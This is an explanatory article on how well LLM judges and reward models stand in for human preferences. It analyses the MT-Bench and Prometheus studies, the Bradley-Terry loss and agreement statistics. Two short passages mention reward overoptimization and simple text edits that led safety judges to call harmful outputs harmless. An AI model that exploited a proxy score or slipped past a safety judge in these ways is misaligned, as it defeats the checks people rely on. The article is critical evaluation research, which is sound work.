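# How well LLM judges and reward models stand in for human preferences: MT-Bench, Prometheus and the validation of proxy scores

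## What judge scores and reward scores are supposed to stand for

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many requests, such as for a travel post or an explanation of inflation for a child, have no single correct answer that a program could check. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer. Because this is slow and expensive, many developers instead use a proxy score, which another language model produces in place of human judgment.

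Proxy scores come from LLM judges and reward models. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to score an answer or to choose the better of two. A reward model learns from records of human preference to give an answer a numerical score, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score higher. The boundary between the two is loose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classes LLM judges as "generative" reward models, since developers also use their verdicts in training. The usual references for judges are MT-Bench, a 2023 study that compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes, and Prometheus, a family of openly available judge models.

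### One prompt, two answers

Skywork, a developer of open reward models, publishes a worked example with its code. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. How many does each person get? Answer A divides 9 apples among three people and gives 3 each as the result. Answer B divides the 9 apples between the two siblings only, which comes to 4.5, and gives 4 each as the result.

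A person who reads both answers will presumably vote for A. The vote is a preference label, which records which answer the person preferred or that they called a tie. It doesn't record how much better A was, why the person preferred it, or whether they checked the arithmetic. The label is also an opinion, and two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A labeler may also reward a confident answer that is wrong.

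An LLM judge can make the same pairwise comparison. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompt the model to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a brief explanation, and end with A, B or a tie. A sound judge would notice that B forgot Jane and would pick A.

In direct assessment, the judge sees one answer at a time and rates it, in the MT-Bench version from 1 to 10. A might get a 9 and B a 3, which implies the same preference. Direct assessment requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues note that separate ratings may miss subtle differences between two answers and probably shift more when the developer changes the judge model.

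A reward model gives each answer a score without reasons. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave A a score of 0.5625 and B a score of −8.5. Its 8-billion-parameter model gave them 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models ranked A first, but their scores for A differed by about 13 points.

### How a reward model learns from votes

The scores have no fixed zero because of the way reward models learn. Most of them rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

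P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred, a 1-point lead for A gives 73%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 13.7 means little until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

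To build the model, a developer typically takes a language model and adds a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. The developer then feeds it pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose that early in training the model scores Jane's answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning. If the voter chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the voter chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training shifts the scores toward B by a larger amount. For Skywork's finished 27-billion-parameter model, the gap is about 9.06, which puts the probability above 99.9% and the loss near zero. A careless vote for B would produce a loss of 9.06, so one mistaken label on a clear case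 changes the scores far more than a correct one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number can capture them, only the difference between scores matters, and the labels do not depend on who gave them. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If half the voters like short answers and half like long ones, the model can do no better than score a short and a long answer equally, as it would if everyone found them equally good. A reward score represents the pooled preferences of the people who supplied the labels, and may not match those of any one person.

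### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training goal comes from people's reactions rather than a hand-written reward rule. The policy, the language model in training, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. An LLM judge can supply the score in either procedure. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say that one advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can evaluate it in isolation. What they should measure depends on how they will use the score.

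### Three uses that need different evidence

The most literal use of these scores is to predict one person's choice, and the evidence for that use is agreement with individual votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Each pair came with one user's vote. The models' agreement with these votes, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. By this measure, none of the five predicted individual users' votes well.

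Judges can be better at ranking models than at judging single comparisons, because their errors can cancel out in an average. Two of the five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30, yet each ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order as the voters, with two of the 36 pairs reversed. But the errors don't always cancel out. GPT-6 Luna's ranking barely correlated with the voters' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.17), and the two larger Claude models fell in between at 0.67.

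Arena, which runs the voting site, reports a better result for its own reward model, trained on millions of its users' votes. For models released after the training data ended, the ranking from the reward model's votes correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is strong evidence that the reward model can rank new models on Arena, but it is close to the best case because the training and test votes came from the same site.

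A score used as a training target must tell better from worse among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But choosing the top-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

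Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores followed that pattern. Within a single prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. The scoring format was partly responsible. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better, the recovered improvement in a best-of-two test rose from 21% to 61%, although some deliberately easy pairs inflated those figures. The reference scores came with the dataset, so the experiment tests selection in general more than agreement with any particular voter's preferences.

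A reward model used for reinforcement learning should also give clearly different scores to the answers the policy tends to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when those scores are nearly equal. Accuracy on preference pairs does not detect this problem, because it counts only whether the preferred answer scored higher, not by how much. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. The proof also implies that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. No test on a fixed set of answers can rule out overoptimization, in which training raises the score while the quality it stands for falls.

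### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. Validity is how well the score supports the conclusion drawn from it, which here is about human preference. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as democracy. Repeating a measurement exposes random error, which lowers reliability, but not systematic error, which lowers validity.

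GPT-6 Luna's verdicts are fairly repeatable but often wrong, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have found little to worry about. Han and Kim ran the judges three times on 500 of their pairs, and Luna gave the same verdict all three times on 81% of them. Yet its kappa with the voters was 0.05. Single votes are noisy, which may explain some of that disagreement. Noise is less likely to explain the results for whole systems, which average over many votes. Among the pairs of systems with a clear human winner, Luna's verdicts also produced a clear winner in 14, and that winner matched the voters' in seven, no better than chance.

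Agreement with people can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of two answers, not their substance, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Such a predictor is perfectly repeatable, but it would be useless for deciding whether B forgot to count Jane. The paper therefore proposes two tests for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it should change when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that did well on the first test averaged 0.945 on it and 0.319 on the second.

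### The case for using judges anyway

Human votes are hard to collect. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions. A developer with an LLM judge can repeat a comparison of that size whenever a model changes. Arena says its reward model produces a ranking in under an hour, while live voting takes days. Zheng and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, excluding ties, and this result did much to make the use of LLM judges respectable.

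Their second reason was that judges explain their verdicts. One of the failures they reported shows how this can help. The question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. Answer A was $115 and answer B was $295. GPT-4 correctly wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, but put the sum at $295 and declared B correct. When asked the question on its own, it got $280. The explanation lets a reader quickly spot the addition error, which a bare "B" would have hidden. But it cannot establish why the model chose B. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the studies they reviewed checked whether such explanations were coherent or stable, but never whether they faithfully reflected what produced the verdict.

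### Four assumptions under dispute

That objection is part of a wider argument in the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, which claims that researchers adopted LLM judges before anyone had properly examined four assumptions behind them.

One assumption is that an LLM judge can stand in for human judgment. Researchers usually support this by showing that the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the ratings are often poor and the comparison loose. They use the example of SummEval, a standard set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated fluency from 1 to 5 using a written definition. Later studies compared LLM judges against these ratings but changed the scale, showed the summaries singly or in pairs, and sometimes rewrote or dropped the definition. The judges' scores and the human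 ratings may therefore not measure the same quality, even if they correlate.

Their review also finds weak support for the assumption that LLMs are capable evaluators. Judges often replace the criteria in the prompt with their own reading of them, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. The order and length of answers also affect their judgments. In one study of safety judges, which screen for harmful text, simple changes to the text caused a judge to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

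Scalability, the third assumption, has a drawback when developers use related models to write training data, supply the reward and grade the result. Judges tend to favor answers from their own model family, so the final grade may partly reflect how closely the model is related to its judge. On cost-effectiveness, Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people, but argue that the price leaves out energy use, social bias and crowdworkers' lost income. They compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers once praised it in similar terms, but the quality of its data later declined.

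The paper relies on a selective reading of much-cited work, as its authors acknowledge, so it shows how these assumptions can fail but not how often they do. Its most serious point is about human ratings. If the ratings are unsound, a judge's agreement with them, high or low, is weak evidence of its quality, and going back to human evaluation would not by itself solve the problem. Someone could accept all of the argument about cost and still find that a judge predicts preferences well.

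Three of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for anyone who builds a judge. The questions are grouped into five cards: the context of use, the evaluation criteria, the prototype, the final pipeline, and the evaluation of the judge itself. They range from who the evaluation is for to what harm a wrong result could do. The prototype card asks for a pilot on a small sample of random and hard cases before the full run.

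The cards are based on a principle from measurement theory that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted in a particular setting, not of the judge itself. A team that adopts a judge because an earlier paper "validated" it is relying on evidence about other prompts, other raters and perhaps another use. The cards come from a review of good practice, and nobody has yet shown that teams who fill them in end up with better judges.

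## How the MT-Bench study compared GPT-4 with human voters

Zheng and colleagues got the figure of more than 80% agreement from two experiments they ran in 2023. In a small, controlled one, GPT-4 and paid labelers compared answers to a fixed set of questions. In the other, GPT-4 judged conversations that visitors to Chatbot Arena had already voted on.

### Questions, models and voters

The researchers wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions themselves, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. A math question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The second turn asks which x makes f(x) equal 0, so a model that got the first turn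 right already has the answer.

Six models of widely varying quality answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. When a user asked it for three ways that central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, it mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 2,400 comparisons over 80 questions with two turns each.

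The 58 labelers came from more than ten universities and earned $20 for judging 20 questions. They saw answers from two anonymous models and voted on the first turn, then on the second. Their instructions were close to GPT-4's prompt, with the same list of qualities to weigh and the same warnings about order and length. For some math and reasoning questions, they could look at a reference solution. They were also asked on screen to use the tie button sparingly, an instruction that GPT-4's default prompt did not include.

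This produced about 3,000 votes, or 3,300 in the version described in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind the study. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found two or more human ratings for only 761 of the roughly 2,400 comparisons, and 599 of those had exactly two. Any figure for how often people agreed therefore comes from about a third of the comparisons.

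In the Arena experiment, unpaid visitors typed whatever they liked. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from about 30,000. The sample covered nine models and came from 2,114 IP addresses.

### Judging each pair in both orders

LLM judges often favor an answer because of its position. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first as more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer, which now came first, for the same reason.

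To reduce position bias, the researchers ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict changed, they recorded a tie. Another option, which needs half as many runs, is to run each comparison once in a random order. Position effects then tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

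For the second turn, the researchers settled on a prompt that contained both full conversations and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question. When they split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which model had said what. In one case, the follow-up question asked for a concrete plan for the second idea in the model's earlier list, and GPT-4 looked up the second idea in model B's list and marked model A down for not planning it.

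Under the both-orders rule, a tie from GPT-4 may mean that it rated the answers equal or that its verdict changed when the order changed. A labeler's tie means only that the person clicked the tie button. Tie-excluded agreement drops both kinds of GPT-4 tie, so it describes GPT-4 only where its preference was stable.

Excluding ties probably skews the sample toward questions with checkable answers and away from open-ended ones, for which developers most need a substitute for human preferences. In the study's test of position effects, GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first for 86% of math and coding pairs, but for only 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs.

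### The agreement figures

Zheng and colleagues define agreement between GPT-4 and people as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeler give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They measure agreement among people the same way, using two different labelers. Random guessing would give 33% agreement with ties included and 50% with ties excluded.

| MT-Bench comparison | Three-way agreement | Tie-excluded agreement |
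|---|---|---|
| First turn: GPT-4 and a labeler | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| First turn: two labelers | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Second turn: GPT-4 and a labeler | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Second turn: two labelers | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |

The well-known 85% agreement figure comes from the 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the labeler picked a winner. In the other 484 (36%), at least one of them had a tie. The shares for the full set can be estimated from the rounded percentages. GPT-4 and the labeler picked the same winner in about 54% of comparisons, picked opposite winners in about 10%, and both had a tie in about 12%. In the remaining 24% or so, one picked a winner and the other had a tie.

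For two labelers, the same calculation gives 54%, 9%, 24% and 13%. GPT-4's disagreements with people, like people's disagreements with each other, were mostly over whether there was a winner and less often over which answer it was. GPT-4 and a labeler gave different verdicts about a third of the time, not the 15% that a reader might infer from "85% agreement".

The researchers also had GPT-4 rate each answer separately, a method called direct assessment, and counted the higher-rated answer as the winner. On first turns, this matched the labelers on 60% of comparisons when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. The 60% figure is lower partly because equal ratings produced more ties. GPT-4's direct and pairwise judgments agreed on 70% of comparisons with ties and 97% without, so they rarely picked opposite winners. This is a good argument for direct assessment, the cheaper method,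 if close calls don't matter much.

### Whether GPT-4 did better than people

Zheng and colleagues describe the 85% as even higher than the 81% agreement among humans. The gap is 4 points, and the size of the samples gives a margin of error for it. If every vote were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 859 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 479) ≈ 0.0425

or about 4.25 points. The true gap could then plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to a little over 8 points.

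The real margin is wider, because the votes are not independent. They all concern the same 80 questions, and each labeler judged at least 20 of them, so one badly worded question or eccentric labeler affects many comparisons. If this doubled the variance, which is only a guess, the margin would be 6 points. The two percentages also cover different sets of comparisons, since GPT-4's includes those with only one human vote.

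Even a clear lead would not show that GPT-4 was the better judge. The researchers note that their averaging method can understate how much people agree with each other relative to how much GPT-4 agrees with them. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), pooling votes into a single label also often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans when the human raters disagree.

The data support the more modest claim that GPT-4 was on par with people. With a margin of error of 6 points, GPT-4 could be about 2 points behind the labelers, but probably not much more. On three-way agreement, it was 3 points ahead on the first turn and 1 point behind on the second, both within that margin. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from the same group, called the two levels of agreement "comparable" and recommended LLM judges "if used carefully".

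Newer models have not clearly raised the agreement rate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several models from 2026, on the same MT-Bench labels and found agreement of 79% to 85%. They excluded only the human ties, so the numbers are not strictly comparable with those from 2023.

### The Arena result

On the Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voter in 64% of 3,066 comparisons when ties were included and in 87% of the 1,944 without ties. Agreement was about the same as on MT-Bench, although Arena visitors asked their own questions and had no list of criteria. This answers the possible objection that GPT-4 and the MT-Bench labelers agreed because they had nearly the same instructions. Each Arena conversation had only one voter, so agreement between people could not be measured for comparison.

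The Arena data also show how little tie-excluded agreement can reveal about a judge.

| Judge on Arena votes | Three-way agreement | Tie-excluded agreement | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had almost the same scores when ties were excluded. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had many more ties, though, partly because their verdicts changed more often with the order of the answers, and excluding ties left those inconsistent verdicts out of the count. Zheng and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, on 20,000 Arena votes. It reached 85.5% without ties, close to GPT-4, but only 56.8% with them.

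*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) later had GPT-4.1 judge each pair of Arena answers only once, in random order. GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the voter's winner 2,298 times and the other answer 1,102 times, so agreement excluding ties was about 68%. Using a single run probably explains some of the difference from 87%, because verdicts that would have flipped in the other order still counted as wins or losses. It can't explain all of the difference, because the votes were not the same as those of 2023.

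### Agreement when two models are close

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agreement with people varied widely between pairs of models. With ties excluded, agreement rose from about 70% for pairs with the closest win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with the most unequal ones.

GPT-4 was also more consistent when the models differed more in quality. When it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which were close in quality, it gave the same verdict 67.5% of the time after the two answers were swapped. That rose to 73.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, and to 98.8% with LLaMA-13B.

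The 85% agreement partly depends on which six models the researchers chose. If half the comparisons came from pairs with 70% agreement and half from pairs with 100%, the average would be 85%, though no pair was close to it. Adding another weak model like LLaMA-13B would raise the average even if the judge were no better.

This matters because developers often need to compare models that are close, such as a new version and the one before it. Suppose people prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons, and the judge matches them 70% of the time whichever version they prefer. The judge will then pick the new version in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of comparisons, which shrinks a 10-point lead to 4 points. Distinguishing 52% from an even split takes about 2,400 independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, compared with about 400 for 55%. If the judge's errors favor one version, for example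 because its answers are longer, more comparisons won't correct the bias.

People disagree more with each other when two answers are about equally good, which partly explains why GPT-4 matched only 70% of their votes on close pairs. The plot doesn't show how often people agreed with each other on those pairs, so another person might not have matched more votes than GPT-4 did.

More recent work suggests that the models being compared are now usually close in quality. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, ran eight open-weight judges on about 25,000 Arena comparisons each, covering 55 models. They also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the preference flipped. The judges agreed with voters 44% to 49% of the time with ties included, and 72% to 78% when both sides picked a winner. These figures are well below the 64% and 87% from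 2023, although the judges, prompts and languages also differed. The judges scored top models close together, with a median difference of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale between two models from the top quarter of the leaderboard, compared with about 1.5 between a model from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter.

In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) looked at votes on 20 newer and stronger models. The judges' agreement with the voters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers labeled 200 prompts in English and French themselves, their own kappa was about 0.2. This small, informal comparison suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the votes rather than the judges. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) similarly reports that no judge reliably told apart two models with similar Elo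 scores, which are ratings calculated from wins and losses.

A developer choosing between two close models should therefore look at how often GPT-4 agrees with human voters on similarly close pairs, rather than rely on the 85%, and compare that with how often two people agree on the same pairs.

### When labelers saw GPT-4's reasons

When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's in the MT-Bench study, the screen displayed GPT-4's verdict and explanation. The labeler could call the judgment reasonable and keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong. Across all these disagreements, labelers found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

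Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people make better judgments, and sometimes it probably did. In their example, the user asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully, and GPT-4 pointed out that one answer never mentioned ethics. A labeler who had missed that requirement had good reason to switch.

But we can't tell from this result whether the labelers who switched had recognized a mistake or had just been persuaded, because they saw a fluent argument for only one side. A useful control would have shown some labelers an argument against a vote on which they and GPT-4 agreed. If about a third of them had switched as well, the 34% would mostly show how easily people change their minds about close calls. Another control would have used reasons written by a fellow labeler.

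*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides good evidence that people follow a model's suggestions in subjective tasks. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Without help, the labels chosen by a majority of workers had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Grading GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones raised its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.47 to 0.79.

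The crowdworkers saw the suggestions before they answered, while the MT-Bench labelers saw GPT-4's judgments after voting, which probably influenced them less. Still, only the votes cast before labelers saw GPT-4's judgment on a question can serve as evidence of agreement, since votes changed to match that judgment would raise the agreement rate. Even these initial votes may not be fully independent, because a labeler who has seen GPT-4's objections to several earlier votes may start to apply the same standards to the next question. The study did not test for this. A new study could avoid the problem by showing GPT-4's reasons only after labelers have cast all their votes.

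The 75% figure is easier to accept as it stands. In most disagreements with GPT-4, an informed person could see the case for the other answer. This fits the finding that GPT-4 and the labelers rarely picked opposite winners, and it means a single vote is often a weak basis for calling a judge wrong.

### What the votes left out

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the study focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety. They expected that the method could be adapted to honesty and harmlessness by changing the prompt, but they didn't test this. GPT-4's high agreement with people on travel posts and algebra is weak evidence that it would agree with them about whether an answer is dangerous.

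"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also notes that the study combines several parts of helpfulness, such as accuracy, relevance and creativity, into one verdict. A labeler might prefer answer A because it is correct, and GPT-4 might prefer it because it is more detailed. The study counts this as agreement, but the two could easily disagree on another question where the more detailed answer is wrong.

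## How the Prometheus judges were trained and tested against people

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to score an answer on one criterion that the user chooses, such as whether it is formal enough to send to a boss, whereas the MT-Bench study asked for one overall verdict. GPT-4 could already score by a chosen criterion, but outsiders couldn't inspect it, OpenAI could change it without notice, and by the researchers' estimate it could cost more than $2,000 to compare four models in four sizes on 1,000 questions. Prometheus is an open model that anyone can download and run, and its weights stay the same.

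Kim and colleagues concluded that Prometheus was on par with GPT-4 when it had a scoring rubric and a reference answer. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still cites this conclusion, including both conditions. The evidence from human scores comes from a test on 45 answers, and the larger tests were less favorable to Prometheus.

### Training data written by GPT-4

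The researchers first wrote 50 rubrics, each with a question about the answer and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to invent a new one, then to paraphrase it. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions like those a user might type, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5, for a total of 20,000 instructions.

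In the last step, GPT-4 received an instruction, its rubric, the reference answer and a target score, and wrote an answer that would earn that score, then feedback explaining why. Repeating this for all five scores on each of 20,000 instructions produced the 100,000 answers with feedback that make up the Feedback Collection. To keep the judge from learning to favor one score or to reward length, the collection has the same number of answers at each score, with about the same average length.

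A "3" in this dataset is an answer that GPT-4 wrote when asked for an answer worth a 3, and no person graded it. GPT-4 didn't hit its targets very precisely. When it later graded a test set made in the same way, its grades correlated at only 0.74 with the scores it had aimed for.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. Each judge reads the instruction, the answer, the reference answer and the rubric. It writes feedback, then gives an integer score from 1 to 5.

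### One rubric and one answer

One rubric in the human test is "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" Its score descriptions are roughly as follows.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full of jargon, so a non-expert couldn't follow it |
| 2 | Some explanation, but still heavy with jargon |
| 3 | Fairly clear, though a non-expert might struggle |
| 4 | Mostly clear, with a few complex terms |
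| 5 | Completely clear, with no reliance on jargon |

The instruction asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand. The answer calls photosynthesis a biochemical reaction, gives the chemical formulas of water and glucose, and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts. The reference answer compares plants to chefs, leaves to solar panels and roots to straws.

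Prometheus and GPT-4 both gave the answer a 3. Prometheus's feedback was that the answer left several terms unexplained and had no analogies a child could relate to. This was fair, except that the feedback listed "photosynthesis" as unexplained when the answer defines it in the first sentence. GPT-4's feedback credited the answer with using analogies, but there are none. An annotator rated the two pieces of feedback as equally good.

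### What happened without the reference answer

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter judge several times, leaving out one part of the training setup each time to see which parts mattered. The table shows how well each version's scores correlated with GPT-4's. The first two columns come from Feedback Bench, a test set that GPT-4 wrote in the same way as the training data. Vicuna Bench is a separate set of 80 chat questions.

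| Version of the judge | Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

On Feedback Bench, leaving out the reference answer lowered the judge's performance most. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge with a reference doesn't have to solve the problem itself and can concentrate on the answer. The judge may also be using the reference as a shortcut. GPT-4 could see the reference when it wrote the graded answers, so an answer's similarity to it may indicate the intended score.

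On Vicuna Bench, leaving out the rubric hurt performance almost as much. The Feedback Bench instructions were written around their rubrics, so a judge could often guess the criterion from the instruction, which is harder to do with an ordinary chat question.

Someone has to supply a reference answer for every question, which is a practical drawback. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate the references for Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, so a user who copied the procedure would still need GPT-4 or a similar model, though only once per question.

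### The correlation of 0.897 with human scores

For the human test, nine paid annotators each scored 45 answers from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 5. Each answer had its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5.

With only 45 answers, these correlations are imprecise. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation r is to convert it with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert back. For Prometheus,

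atanh(0.897) ± 1.96 / √42 ≈ 1.457 ± 0.302

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.94, if the 45 instances are independent. The interval for GPT-4 is about 0.79 to 0.93. The test therefore can't tell which of the two was closer to people. It does show that both did better than GPT-3.5, whose interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.61.

The selection of answers may also have helped Prometheus, because Kim and colleagues left out coding and mathematics, where they acknowledge GPT-4 is hard to match. In one of their own examples, Prometheus missed a bug that GPT-4 found. A C++ program was supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but it overwrote that word with each new word it read, and so counted every word. GPT-4 gave the program a 3, while Prometheus gave it a 5 and praised it as correct and well documented.

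GPT-4 had also written the Feedback Bench answers to vary from terrible to excellent, and a wide range of quality raises correlation, just as it raised agreement on MT-Bench. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference in scores, so a judge that always scored one point too low could still have a correlation of 1.0.

Another problem with the questionnaire is that annotators could read the two models' feedback, including the scores, before giving their own score. The researchers told them to answer the questions in order, scoring first and then comparing the feedback, but both pieces of feedback appeared further down the same form.

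### Whether people preferred the feedback

Annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. If the nine annotators were split evenly among the three pairs of models, this figure comes from at most 135 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 8 points, so the preference is barely distinguishable from an even split. When annotators rejected GPT-4's feedback, it was mostly for being too general, and when they rejected Prometheus's, it was mostly for being too critical.

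An annotator's preference for a piece of feedback doesn't show that the feedback was correct. In one case, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he must be facing south. The answer under review first gave west and then east. GPT-4 scored it 3, and its feedback gave the correct direction, south. Prometheus scored it 1, but its feedback gave the direction as west. The annotator rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract. A 1 is defensible for a wrong answer, but a developer who used Prometheus's explanation to correct the answer would have introduced another error.

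### Weaker results on MT-Bench

On other tests in the same paper, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus was much further from GPT-4.

| Test | Materials given to the judge | Compared with | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 selected answers | Specific rubric and reference | Human scores | 0.897 | 0.882 |
| MT-Bench answers | Specific rubric and reference | GPT-4's scores | 0.473 | 0.952 (with itself) |
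| MT-Bench votes | General rubric, no reference | Human votes, ties included | 57.7% | 63.9% |

The first two rows look hard to reconcile. If Prometheus and GPT-4 both agreed closely with people, they should also have agreed with each other. There is a formula for how closely. Write r_PH for Prometheus's correlation with people, r_GH for GPT-4's, and r_PG for the correlation between the two models. Then

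r_PG ≥ r_PH × r_GH − √((1 − r_PH²)(1 − r_GH²))

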